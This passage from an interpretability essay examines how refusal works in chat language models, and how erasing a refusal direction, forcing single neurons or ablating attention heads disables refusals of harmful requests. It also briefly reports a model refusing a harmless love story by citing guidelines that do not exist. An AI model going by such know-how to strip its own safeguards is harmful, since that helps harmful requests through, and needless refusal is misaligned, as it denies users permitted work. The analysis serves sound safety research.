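The first two circuits differ greatly in redundancy, but erasing the direction has the same effect on both. This would be true even with dormant backups. If ten spare heads could each write 1 unit along $r$ when one of the usual writers was missing, removing a writer would leave the total at 10, but erasing the direction would still reduce it to 0.

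If other directions carried enough of the refusal signal, the model would keep refusing after the refusal direction $r$ was erased. If it stops refusing, that is good evidence that its refusals depend on a shared direction with no adequate substitute, at least for the requests tested. The result provides almost no evidence about how many components write to that direction.

For comparison, the yeast genes *MRS3* and *MRS4* each encode an iron carrier. Depriving the cell of iron would harm it whether it had one kind of carrier or ten, because none of them would have iron to carry. The experiment would show that the cell needs iron, but counting the kinds of carrier would require deleting genes.

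### How many components write along the line

An earlier experiment by Arditi and Obeso found something similar to the ten-writer circuit. Their 2023 post, *Refusal mechanisms*, describes six attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat that write along similar directions on harmful requests. When Arditi and Obeso copied these heads' outputs from a harmful request into a run on a harmless one, the model hedged its answer. It refused outright when they doubled the copied outputs.

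Arditi reported in a comment that removing the same six heads on harmful requests did not stop the model from refusing, and neither did replacing their outputs with those from a harmless request. But subtracting the heads' shared direction from the residual stream did suppress refusal. Other components must therefore have been able to trigger refusal without the six heads, and the subtraction apparently counteracted those components' signal too. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment was limited to simple requests for instructions to make some object, and subtraction can push the signal below its normal range.

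Later measurements also found that many components write along the refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured the contributions of one model's attention heads by comparing the refusal direction with matched controls. The strongest head supplied 11.7% of the heads' total contribution, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP layers did 38% of the writing, and at least one head wrote against refusal.

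The spread may be narrower in other models. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) also found small contributions scattered across many MLP layers. But in Mistral-3.2-Small and Qwen3-4B, one early attention component contributed more than many components much closer to the layer where the researchers measured the direction. These measurements show that a model can have one effective refusal direction and dozens of components writing along it. They were taken during normal activity, so they don't show which components could compensate if others were removed.

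The components that write along the direction also respond to different things. *finding features causally upstream of refusal* traced which earlier features most influenced the refusal direction on particular prompts. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential was a feature for sexual content. This arrangement resembles the missing-backup circuit with its separate detectors, except that the direction takes the place of component A.

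### Zero is the harmless value

The erasure sets the signal along $r$ to zero, and as in any ablation, the replacement value matters. According to Arditi, the signal is strongly positive on harmful requests and close to zero on most harmless ones, so the erasure gives later layers roughly the value they would receive from a harmless request.

This makes zero a sensible choice, because the later layers have often received that value before. But it also means that the erasure may both delete information and signal to the later layers that the request is harmless, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. A model might respond differently if it received no usable signal, though it is hard to say what the absence of one would look like in a transformer.

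### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by averaging, which yields one vector per layer and token position. Wollschläger and colleagues instead trained directions so that erasing one would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it would cause refusal.

They then looked for whole regions of such directions. They trained a set of perpendicular vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ so that every combination

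$$\lambda_1 b_1+\lambda_2 b_2+\dots+\lambda_N b_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

would also work as a refusal direction, leaving out the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. These combinations form a cone. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them, and with three it is a solid corner. The coefficients can't be negative, because pushing backwards along one vector could cancel the push towards refusal along another.

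The researchers drew 256 directions at random from each cone and erased them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, and faster in smaller models. Larger models have longer residual-stream vectors (5,120 numbers in Qwen 2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version), which may leave more room for distinct refusal directions.

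So $r$ is not the only direction whose erasure stops refusal. This suggests that refusal is not highly redundant, because if the four or five directions were backups for one another, the model would keep refusing after one was erased. In the ten-writer example, if the 10 units were divided equally among four perpendicular lines, erasing one line would leave 7.5 units, well above the 3 that refusal needs.

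If every single erasure works, either refusal must require nearly the full signal, or the lines carrying that signal must depend on one another. Both would make refusal more fragile, just as some paralogs make a cell more fragile because their proteins depend on each other.

### Why perpendicular directions can depend on each other

Two directions are orthogonal, or perpendicular, if $r\cdot v=0$. Erasing $v$ from a vector then leaves its component along $r$ unchanged:

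$$r\cdot\big(x-v\,(v\cdot x)\big)=r\cdot x-(r\cdot v)(v\cdot x)=r\cdot x.$$

This holds for one vector at one point in the model, but what the next layer writes along $r$ can depend on the component along $v$. Suppose that $x$ has 4 units along $v$ and none along $r$, and that the next layer writes half of the amount along $v$ onto $r$. Normally, the layer writes 2 units onto $r$. If the experimenter erases $v$ first, it writes none, even though $v$ and $r$ are perpendicular.

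Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence in practice. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one and measured both on 128 harmful requests. Erasing either direction weakened the other in later layers. Perpendicular directions in a cone may therefore be different ways of influencing the same process.

They proposed a stricter test called representational independence. Let $\cos(x^{(l)},r)$ be the cosine of the angle between $r$ and the residual stream at layer $l$, which measures how strongly the model expresses $r$ relative to everything else in the vector. Let $\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{v}$ be the residual stream when $v$ has been erased at every layer up to that point. Two directions are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

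$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},r\big)=\cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{v},r\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)},v\big)=\cos\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{r},v\big).$$

In other words, erasing either direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other.

The researchers trained directions to meet this condition approximately, requiring each to be independent of the averaged direction and of every independent direction found before it. They found several that still reduced refusal. The later ones were less effective, but all did clearly better than random directions. Unlike the directions in a cone, each had only a partial effect by itself. Erasing the first one produced harmful answers to roughly a third of the test requests.

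Erasing the independent directions together worked better than erasing them one at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, the harmful-help score rose with each additional direction, and with four or more it exceeded the score from erasing the averaged direction. Erasing several averaged directions from different layers together worked no better than erasing one. So the independent directions seem to carry partly different signals, while the averaged directions seem to be versions of the same signal.

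But representational independence does not guarantee separate refusal mechanisms. Suppose $r$ and $v$ each add 5 units to a third direction, $w$, which controls the reply. Erasing $r$ halves the signal along $w$ without affecting $v$, so $r$ and $v$ pass the test even though both act through $w$. The researchers also enforced the condition only in the first 90% of layers, so independent directions could still interact in the remaining layers. They stopped there because enforcing it close to the output restricted what the model could write.

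### What remains after one direction is erased

Erasing one direction rarely removes all refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), doing so reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 65% to 20%, so nearly a third of the refusals remained. The paper distinguishes causal linearity, where erasing one direction substantially changes behaviour, from representational linearity, where one direction summarises the model's activity well. Both held reasonably well for harmful requests, but neither held for mistaken refusals of harmless ones. For harmful requests, the researchers computed a separate refusal direction for each type of task, and a single direction captured 79.7% of that set.

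Results from Wollschläger and colleagues are some evidence against the idea that refusals survive only because averaging gives an imprecise direction, which misses some of the true signal. In all seven models, erasing their trained direction produced a harmful-help score within 2.3 points of the score for the averaged direction. Training also reduced the side effects, cutting the loss on TruthfulQA by 40% on average. The evidence is limited, though, because the training targets were replies that the model had given with the averaged direction erased. Training a direction to reproduce those replies would do little to remove the refusals that remained in them.

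The harmful-help scores also don't measure exactly how much refusal survived. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score of 53.1 might reflect some outright refusals, or compliant but poor answers from a small model. Telling these apart would require reading the low-scoring replies or running a separate refusal classifier.

### The case for a single direction

A defender of the single-direction view can accept nearly all these results and argue that the extra directions feed into one mechanism. When another researcher found two perpendicular vectors that each suppressed refusal when added at an early layer, Arditi predicted that their effects on later layers would be very similar. He also reported that the erasure matters only in a narrow band of layers, which would make sense if different signals converge there before they determine the reply.

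Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found a structure like this in Llama 3 8B. They studied how the model's activity shifted when they trained it to refuse more reliably. One dominant direction governed refusal. Several smaller perpendicular directions represented features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and they strengthened or weakened the dominant one.

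Further support comes from Joad and colleagues, who computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, covering several kinds of refusal. Many of these directions were far from parallel, but adding almost any of them made the models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. This is fairly weak evidence for a shared component, because adding a direction strongly made the models refuse nearly everything, which could hide differences between the directions. Better evidence for a large shared component is that erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets eliminated between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals in three models. But erasing directions from single sets eliminated less than a quarter of refusals in 27 of 33 cases, so the result depends heavily on which requests are used to compute the direction.

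The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B are harder to explain if refusal depends on a single direction. The researchers trained them so that erasing them would leave the averaged direction, $r$, close to its normal strength through most of the model, yet erasing four of them stopped refusal more effectively than erasing $r$. A normal signal along $r$ was apparently not enough to make the model refuse without the other signals. There may still be a single refusal direction that takes $r$ and the others as inputs in the last layers, which the independence condition did not cover.

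## Forcing a single neuron to the opposite value

Erasing the refusal direction cancels the output of many components at once. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether changing one neuron could have the same effect. They held a single MLP neuron at a fixed value in each of seven chat models, and the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. They concluded that safety is "not robustly distributed across model weights" and depends on individual neurons. But they set the neuron to a value far from zero and opposite in sign to its normal activity, which is different from removing it.

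### One neuron in seven models

The researchers tested five Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion. For each model, they chose the neuron and value that worked best on 191 harmful requests, then tested that pair on 100 others. A judge model counted a request as answered only if the reply was coherent and not a refusal. The researchers avoided using lists of refusal phrases, which would miss replies that decline by arguing the opposite of what the user asked for.

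The table compares the average results with those for erasing the refusal direction. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems.

| Intervention | Harmful requests answered | Change in MMLU (points) | Change in GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron held at a fixed value | 91.7% | −8.8 | −1.2 |
| One neuron, with the value scaled to the request | 90.4% | −0.6 | −0.1 |
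| Refusal direction erased at every layer | 93.1% | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The fixed value worked least well in the smallest model, which answered 77% of the requests, and best in two models that answered 98%. Llama Guard 3, used as a second check, classified about 92% of the replies as unsafe, both for the fixed value and for the erased direction.

The milder version in the second row first measures how active the neuron is on the request. It applies roughly the full forced value if the neuron is strongly active and only a small push if it is quiet. This avoids nearly all the loss of general knowledge.

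The neurons also detect harmful requests well. On a test that includes harmless requests designed to look harmful, a single neuron's activity separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.9 in six of the seven models. Llama Guard 3, a full language model trained for this task, reached 0.975.

Four of the Qwen3 models have public base versions, from before safety training, in which the same neurons already responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. In three of these base versions, the neuron was active on harmful words such as "bomb", whereas in the chat versions it was most active just before the reply began. Kazemi and colleagues infer that safety training connected an existing signal to refusal instead of creating a new one. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) reports a similar result for larger sets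 of neurons. Base models had neurons that distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but changing them altered the topic of the text and had little effect on refusal.

A neuron can detect harm accurately without being the only one that does, so its accuracy doesn't show that refusal depends on it.

### How large the push is

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, and context determines how much of it the neuron adds. Holding the neuron at a constant value removes this gating, so the neuron adds the same amount of the vector in every context.

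Let $a$ be the neuron's usual activity on harmful requests and $w$ its fixed vector. The neuron normally adds $aw$ to the stream. Forcing it to $-ka$, which is $k$ times its usual size with the sign reversed, changes the stream by

$$-ka\,w-a\,w=-(1+k)\,a\,w .$$

Setting the neuron to zero would change the stream by only $-aw$. In the seven models, $k$ ranged from roughly 3 to 35, so the intervention changed the stream about 4 to 36 times as much as zeroing it would.

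The difference is even greater on harmless requests. The neuron barely activates there, so zeroing it would do almost nothing, but forcing it still adds $-kaw$ at every token. This probably explains most of the lost knowledge. Relative to normal activity, this addition was largest in the 70-billion-parameter model, which lost 18.2 points on MMLU, and smallest in the smallest model, which lost 0.6. The other five models fell in between on both measures, but seven models are too few to establish a precise relationship.

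### Muller's classes of mutation

Geneticists distinguish losing a gene from having a version that works against the normal one. In 1932 Hermann Muller sorted mutations into five classes by how they change a gene's function. Amorphs eliminate the normal function, hypomorphs reduce it, hypermorphs increase it, antimorphs oppose it, and neomorphs give the gene a new function.

Antimorphs can do more damage than deletions. Suppose a protein works only in pairs, and a cell makes 50 copies of it from each of its two copies of the gene. If both gene copies are intact, the cell has 50 working pairs. If one is deleted, the remaining 50 proteins form 25 pairs. If one instead makes a defective protein that still pairs up, the cell has 50 pairs, but with random pairing only a quarter of them, about 12, contain two normal proteins, because the defective proteins tie up many of the normal ones.

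The same classes can describe changes to a neuron. Suppose that on a harmful request the neuron supplies 1 unit of refusal signal, other parts of the model supply 3, and the model refuses if the total is at least 2.

| Change to the neuron | Closest class | Neuron supplies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 1 | 4, refuses |
| Halved | Hypomorph | 0.5 | 3.5, refuses |
| Set to zero | Amorph | 0 | 3, refuses |
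| Doubled | Hypermorph | 2 | 5, refuses |
| Forced to −5 | Antimorph | −5 | −2, complies |

The neuron supplies only a quarter of the signal here, and the model can easily refuse without it. Forcing it to −5 ends refusal because this removes the neuron's own unit and also cancels the 3 units from the other parts. It would also have ended refusal if the neuron had supplied all 4 units, so the result doesn't show whether refusal is spread across the model or concentrated in the neuron.

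Several findings suggest that the real intervention works by counteracting other components. The forced values have the opposite sign to the neuron's normal activity. In two of the seven models, the chosen neuron was also the one in its layer whose fixed vector aligned best with the refusal direction, with cosines of 0.19 and 0.17. The best matches expected by chance were about 0.10 and 0.05, respectively. Reversing such a neuron probably makes it write against the refusal direction, which would cancel what other components write along it. Most of the neuron's output still points elsewhere, which may help explain the damage to general knowledge.

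Pushing a neuron the other way can also cause refusal. When Kazemi and colleagues strengthened a neuron's normal signal and asked the model for a three-sentence love story, it refused, citing platform guidelines that didn't exist. This corresponds to a hypermorph, although it is a single example from one model.

Forcing a neuron to the opposite value might do more than cancel a refusal signal. In ordinary text, one model's neuron responded in its usual direction to adult material and in the opposite direction to warnings and disclaimers, so later layers might also process the request as if it came with a disclaimer. The size of the push could matter too. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model do four different tasks when applied at four different sizes. A value 35 times the normal size may therefore have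 a different effect from a smaller value in the same direction, not just a stronger one.

Muller distinguished antimorphs from neomorphs by changing the amount of the normal gene. More of it weakens an antimorph's effect but leaves a neomorph's unchanged. Researchers could try the equivalent in a model by holding the neuron at its forced value and adding ordinary refusal signal from elsewhere. In the example, 4 extra units would raise the total from −2 to 2 and bring refusal back. If refusal did not return even with a large addition, the forced neuron would probably be doing something other than cancelling the refusal signal.

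### The missing result at zero

The obvious check is to set each neuron to zero and count refusals. Kazemi and colleagues do not report this result, although the range of values they tried began at zero. They kept whichever value worked best, and it was never zero, so zeroing presumably ended fewer refusals than the values they kept. It could still have ended most of them or none.

Zeroing one of these neurons should barely affect general knowledge, because they barely activate on harmless requests. If zeroing had also ended most refusals, it would have been a simpler solution to the MMLU problem than the milder version, which scales the forced value to each request. Zeroing therefore probably did not work well, but confirming this would require the missing numbers.

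Herring and colleagues set 0.1% of the MLP neurons to zero in each of eight chat models, including both Llama models from the single-neuron study. They chose the neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests. They used the same 100 test requests as the single-neuron study but measured refusal with a phrase list. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, zeroing roughly 460 neurons lowered refusal from 90% to 34%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, zeroing roughly 2,300 lowered it from 86% to 18%.

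The results depend on which neurons were removed. In a second set of runs, which used fewer example requests to choose the neurons, refusal fell to 5% in the smaller model and 12% in the larger one, while average MMLU scores stayed within a point of normal. Zeroing hundreds or thousands of neurons therefore damaged general knowledge much less than forcing one neuron to an extreme value.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that ablating 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B changed how the model phrased its refusals but almost never made it comply with harmful requests. Forcing a single neuron in the same model to the opposite value led it to answer 98% of harmful requests.

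These comparisons suggest that removing a few neurons usually affects refusal less than forcing one. They don't show what would happen if researchers zeroed the neurons that Kazemi and colleagues found. The neurons in the two removal studies were mostly near the end of the model, whereas the forced ones were all in the first two thirds of the layers.

The single-neuron study also lacks a control that forces random neurons equally far from their normal activity. Its tests of single coordinates in the residual-stream vector are a partial substitute. Forcing the most effective coordinates led one model to answer 45% of harmful requests and another 39%, well below the results for neurons. So an extreme value in an arbitrary place is probably not enough to produce the neuron results. But the researchers chose those coordinates by the same method as the neurons, and a random-neuron control would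 show more directly how special the chosen neurons are.

### Three sufficient neurons in one model

Kazemi and colleagues found two more neurons in Qwen3-14B that could each end refusal when forced alone, at least on the requests used to select neurons. The researchers suggest that the model has several refusal gates.

If the experiments had removed the neurons instead of forcing them to the opposite value, finding three that could each disable refusal alone would be evidence against redundancy. The same reasoning applies to the several refusal directions that each disabled refusal when erased alone.

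Forcing doesn't support this inference. The next table extends the earlier example to three neurons, with a total signal of 4 and the same threshold of 2.

| Circuit | Zero one neuron | Zero all three | Force one neuron to −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking: each neuron supplies 1 and other parts supply 1 | 3, refuses | 1, complies | −2, complies |
| Missing backup: the signal must pass through all three neurons in turn | complies | complies | complies |
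| Localization elsewhere: each neuron supplies 0.2 and one other component supplies 3.4 | 3.8, refuses | 3.4, refuses | −1.2, complies |

Under all three readings, forcing any one neuron to the opposite value should end refusal. In the last circuit, the neurons contribute so little that the model still refuses with all of them removed, yet forcing any one of them can overpower the component that normally produces refusal. Finding more such neurons would show that refusal can be attacked at more points, but not how many components normally produce it.

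The word "sufficient" causes some of the confusion. Kazemi and colleagues showed that forcing one neuron to the opposite value is sufficient to end refusal. They did not show that the neuron's normal activity is sufficient to cause refusal, or that refusal requires that activity.

The claim about robustness is correct in an important sense. Someone who can alter a model's internal activity can disable most of its refusals by changing one number at each token, which makes the safety mechanism fragile against tampering. But a fragile mechanism can still be widely distributed. Hundreds of neurons might contribute to refusal, with enough overlap that the model would still refuse after losing any dozen of them, and pushing one neuron hard enough in the opposite direction could still override the rest.

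The paper draws a similar conclusion from a second experiment. Strengthening other neurons made three models bring up suicide in reply to unrelated requests, such as one for a poem about the ocean. The researchers take this as evidence that individual neurons encode harmful knowledge. The experiment shows that one neuron can steer a model towards a topic, but the knowledge could be stored in many other places, and removing the neuron might leave that knowledge intact.

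### Whether a neuron is a natural unit to knock out

Deleting a gene is reasonable because a gene usually has its own product and function. Researchers have disagreed about whether the same is true of neurons. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and this view led researchers to sparse autoencoders.

Opinion has since shifted towards neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. Cammarata goes further in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

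Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a critic writing as inneratom-ai planned to test the figure but had not yet done so. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to the essay, found that most neurons in a related model have one dominant role, but that some do have several.

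If each sign of a neuron's activation has a separate function, the neuron is really two units, and forcing it to the opposite sign turns one off and the other on. Zeroing the neuron only when it takes the sign associated with harmful requests would be closer to a knockout. For the neuron that responds to adult material with one sign and disclaimers with the other, this would remove the adult-material signal without adding the disclaimer signal.

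The texts that activate these neurons most strongly also suggest that their usual function is narrower than refusal. In most of the models, the pole that is active on harmful requests responds most strongly to explicit sexual material in ordinary text. Yet forcing the neuron to the opposite value ends refusals of many other kinds of request. This could happen if a neuron that mainly detects one kind of content feeds into a shared refusal mechanism. But a neuron's strongest responses don't reveal everything it does, and these same neurons separate harmful from harmless requests of many kinds.

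A model may not depend on a neuron even if that neuron has a clear function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. For instance, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a program called John the Ripper, two unrelated facts that require the same output. Even so, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to that fact.

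Removing one neuron is also less likely to have a large effect because so many work on each token. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to prevent its prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. The smallest Qwen3 model tested needed about 31,000, and the 14-billion-parameter model needed about 187,000. If refusal works like factual recall, zeroing one neuron will usually change little even when researchers know exactly what it does.

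## Removing attention heads: why studies disagree

A model has far fewer attention heads than neurons, so researchers can feasibly test every one. Different researchers tested all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and all 336 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they got opposite results. In Llama-2, disabling one head made the model answer most of the harmful requests it was given. In the Qwen model, removing any one head had no effect on refusal. The studies used different models and also disabled the heads in different ways.

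### One head in Llama-2

A head computes how much attention to give each earlier token, then copies information from those tokens in proportion. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ablated each step separately. One ablation makes the head attend equally to every token so far, so it writes an average of what it could copy from them. The other leaves the attention unchanged and shrinks the head's output almost to zero.

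They tested two chat models on three public sets of harmful requests. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained no listed refusal phrase and was neither very short nor repetitive. For each request, they chose the head whose ablation most changed the model's predictions. Flattening that head's attention raised the average share of harmful answers from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b, which shares the same base model.

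The chosen head could differ between requests, so the researchers also looked for heads that mattered across a whole set of requests. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of harmful answers when they ablated the top-ranked heads. The first number in each cell is for the MaliciousInstruct set and the second is for JailbreakBench.

| Model and ablation | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
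|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, attention flattened | +63 / +58 | +72 / +68 | +66 / +63 |
| Llama-2, output nearly zeroed | +1 / −1 | +2 / −1 | +3 / 0 |
| Vicuna, attention flattened | +13 / +24 | +9 / +41 | +9 / +36 |
| Vicuna, output nearly zeroed | +11 / +16 | +10 / +4 | +14 / +5 |

Flattening one head in Llama-2 produced most of the effect, and flattening three produced somewhat more. The effect shrank with larger groups, where the damaged model sometimes produced nonsense, which the researchers did not count as harmful. They also flattened each of the 1,024 heads separately, and most had a negligible effect, so the result depends on which head they flatten.

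Only the second ablation removes a head in the usual sense, and it had almost no effect in Llama-2. The claim that one head is crucial therefore depends on an ablation in which the head still writes to the residual stream.

Another of their experiments suggests that safety training mainly changed parts of the model other than the heads. They replaced a safety-trained model's attention weights with those of its base version, from before safety training, and the hybrid refused nearly as well as the original. The heads apparently supply information that the base model already extracted, and safety training taught other parts of the model to refuse based on it. The neurons that Kazemi and colleagues forced also responded to harmful requests before safety training.

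### Every head in a small Qwen model

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) zeroed the output of each attention head in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one head at a time, throughout the reply. The model has 28 layers of 12 heads and normally refuses nearly all the plain harmful requests in the test set. The refusal rate, scored with a list of phrases, fell by 0.00 for each of the 336 heads.

A result this uniform could mean that the code wasn't changing anything, so Kwon compared the model's next-token logits with and without the ablation. Ablating a single head changed the logits by about 23, measured as the length of the vector of changes, and ablating all the attention in a middle layer changed them by about 123, so the ablations were working.

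But this check doesn't show that the heads were doing anything important. The model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and a change of length 23 spread evenly over them would move each logit by only about 0.06. A few logits may have moved much more, but the total isn't enough to tell whether the logits of refusal words were among them.

Removing all 12 heads in the middle layer also left refusal at 100%. Removing the attention in the first layer reduced the refusal count to zero, but Kwon read the replies and found they were gibberish, such as "silly silly noble glorious". Someone who counted refusals using only a phrase list would have concluded that the first layer was the site of refusal. With the attention removed from every layer, the model produced the same meaningless string for every request, harmful or harmless.

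Kwon then tested Phi-3-medium, a model with 14 billion parameters and heavier safety training, by removing attention from each of its 40 layers in turn. Only removing it from the input layer had a sizeable effect, after which the model refused 11 of 16 harmful requests instead of all 16. Its replies also became more repetitive, so general damage to the model probably explains much of the drop. With only 16 requests, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in another layer.

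Kwon's results show that no single head in Qwen2.5-1.5B is necessary for refusing these requests. Kwon concludes that refusal is distributed and redundant, but the results don't establish redundancy, because refusal could instead depend on a compact mechanism outside the attention heads. Kwon acknowledges that MLP neurons or sparse autoencoder features, which remain untested, could contain such a mechanism.

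Scoring each reply as refusal or not could also have hidden real contributions, as it would for component B in the masking model.

### Removing dozens of heads

Removing enough heads together ends many refusals. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked the heads in two Llama and two Qwen models by how strongly each one wrote along the refusal direction. They then removed up to 200 of the top-ranked heads at once and gave the models 50 harmful requests. Once they had removed a moderate number of heads, Llama Guard 3 classified many more replies as harmful. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused a request with all its heads intact but gave a fluent, harmful answer with 50 removed.

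Fifty heads are about 5% of that model's 1,024, which is more than "just a few". That number is also close to the 67 heads that supplied 80% of the total contribution from attention heads to the refusal direction in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*.

The ranking used the size of each head's output along the refusal direction but ignored its sign, so the removed group could include heads whose output opposes refusal. Removing those heads should make the model refuse more, which would partly cancel the effect of removing the others.

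Removing smaller groups of heads can have almost no effect. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that removing up to 20 top-ranked heads flipped at most one refusal in each of three models.

### Heads that keep their signal under attack

Many heads respond to harmful requests, whether or not refusal depends on them. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) measured how much each head in the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B contributed to the refusal signal. Of 416 heads, 118 clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In the first 15 layers of Llama-2, 82 of 480 heads did.

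The researchers then compared requests that the models refused with disguised versions that the models answered. Most of the heads that had distinguished harmful requests responded similarly to both versions. But 21 heads in Llama-3 and 20 in Llama-2, mostly in the earliest layers, gave a weaker signal for the disguised version. Another 17 heads in Llama-3 and 19 in Llama-2, mostly in middle layers, gave a stronger signal. So a model can answer a disguised request even when many of its heads still respond to it as they do to a harmful one.

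To test whether the weakened heads matter, the researchers subtracted a refusal-related signal from the heads' outputs on ordinary harmful requests. Doing this to eight heads made Llama-3 answer 95.0% of the requests and Llama-2 answer 81.6%. When the researchers did the same to about 20 random heads, the models answered only 4.0% and 10.2%, which is good evidence that the chosen heads influence refusal more than typical heads do.

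Subtracting a fixed amount can push a head's output past zero, so this intervention forces the output rather than removing it, although it is described as an ablation. The result doesn't show what would happen if those eight heads were missing.

They applied the same subtraction to the heads with stronger signals, this time on disguised requests, and measured activity in later layers instead of counting refusals. Average activity fell by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2. Other components must therefore have supplied most of the remaining activity, but this doesn't show that they could produce a refusal.

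### Heads that suppress refusal

Removing a head can also make a model refuse more. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a simple classifier that used a model's internal activity to predict whether it would refuse. In several models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

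The researchers passed each head's output through the classifier separately and found a small group that lowered the refusal score. When they removed about 3% of the heads, the share of replies that Llama Guard 4 classified as harmful fell below 10%. For comparison, two of the models they studied normally gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of the requests in JailbreakBench.

This resembles deleting a gene that inhibits a trait. Tumour suppressor genes, for example, restrain cell division, so cells that lose them tend to divide more. Similarly, removing a negative name mover head from GPT-2 small strengthens the correct answer.

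The evidence for these refusal-suppressing heads is weaker than it first appears. The researchers limited how many heads they removed because removing too many made the text incoherent, and a harm classifier treats gibberish as safe, so some of the measured improvement may reflect degraded text. They also rescaled the model's activity after each removal to keep its overall size stable, so the intervention did more than remove heads. Removing the same number of random heads, with the same rescaling, would show how much of the improvement came from removing these heads in particular.

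Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, tested Llama-2 on requests phrased in a way that weakened refusal, so the intact model already gave harmful answers to between 16% and 58% of them, depending on the set. Zeroing certain single heads raised this share in all three sets, and zeroing certain others lowered it. They generated only the first 32 tokens of each reply, so the scores could miss a later refusal.

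Their choice of starting point probably made small contributions easier to detect. If a model's refusal signal is 1.70 and its threshold is 1, the model still refuses after the signal drops by 0.45. If the wording of the request has already lowered the signal to 1.2, the same drop makes the model stop refusing. Similarly, knocking down *bag2* harmed only zebrafish that already lacked *bag3*.

When refusal starts out weakened, removing a head can also increase it. Kwon's test could not have found a head that suppresses refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, because the model was already refusing nearly everything.

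### Flattening and zeroing compared

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the kind of ablation matters. In Llama-2, flattening the top-ranked head raised harmful answers by about 60 points, while nearly zeroing the top-ranked head changed them by at most 1 point. Kwon used only zeroing. Most of the conflict between the two studies disappears when both models undergo the same kind of ablation.

The ten highest-ranked heads under flattening barely overlapped with the ten highest-ranked under near-zeroing, so the rows of the table may describe different heads. A cleaner comparison would apply both ablations to the same head.

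Zhou and colleagues attribute the large effect of flattening to lost information, because a head that attends equally to everything can no longer pick out the harmful part of a request. But a head with almost no output can't pass on that information either. They suggest that redundancy elsewhere in the model compensates for near-zeroing, but the same redundancy should also compensate for flattening, unless the flattened head does additional harm.

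For example, suppose a request has ten tokens, one of which is a harmful word. An attention head would copy 4 units of refusal signal if it attended only to that word, and −2 units if it attended only to any one of the other nine. It normally attends only to the harmful word. Other parts of the model supply 3 units, and the model refuses if the total is at least 2.

| State of the head | Head writes | Total |
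|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 7, refuses |
| Output zeroed | 0 | 3, refuses |
| Attention flattened | (4 − 18) / 10 = −1.4 | 1.6, complies |

Zeroing the head removes its signal, and the rest of the model compensates. Flattening makes the head write a signal of the opposite sign, which cancels part of what the other components supply. In Muller's terms, the zeroed head is an amorph and the flattened one is an antimorph. Nobody has shown that this happens in Llama-2, but it would explain why flattening has a much larger effect than zeroing. Researchers could check by measuring what the flattened head writes along the refusal direction.

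### Models as strains

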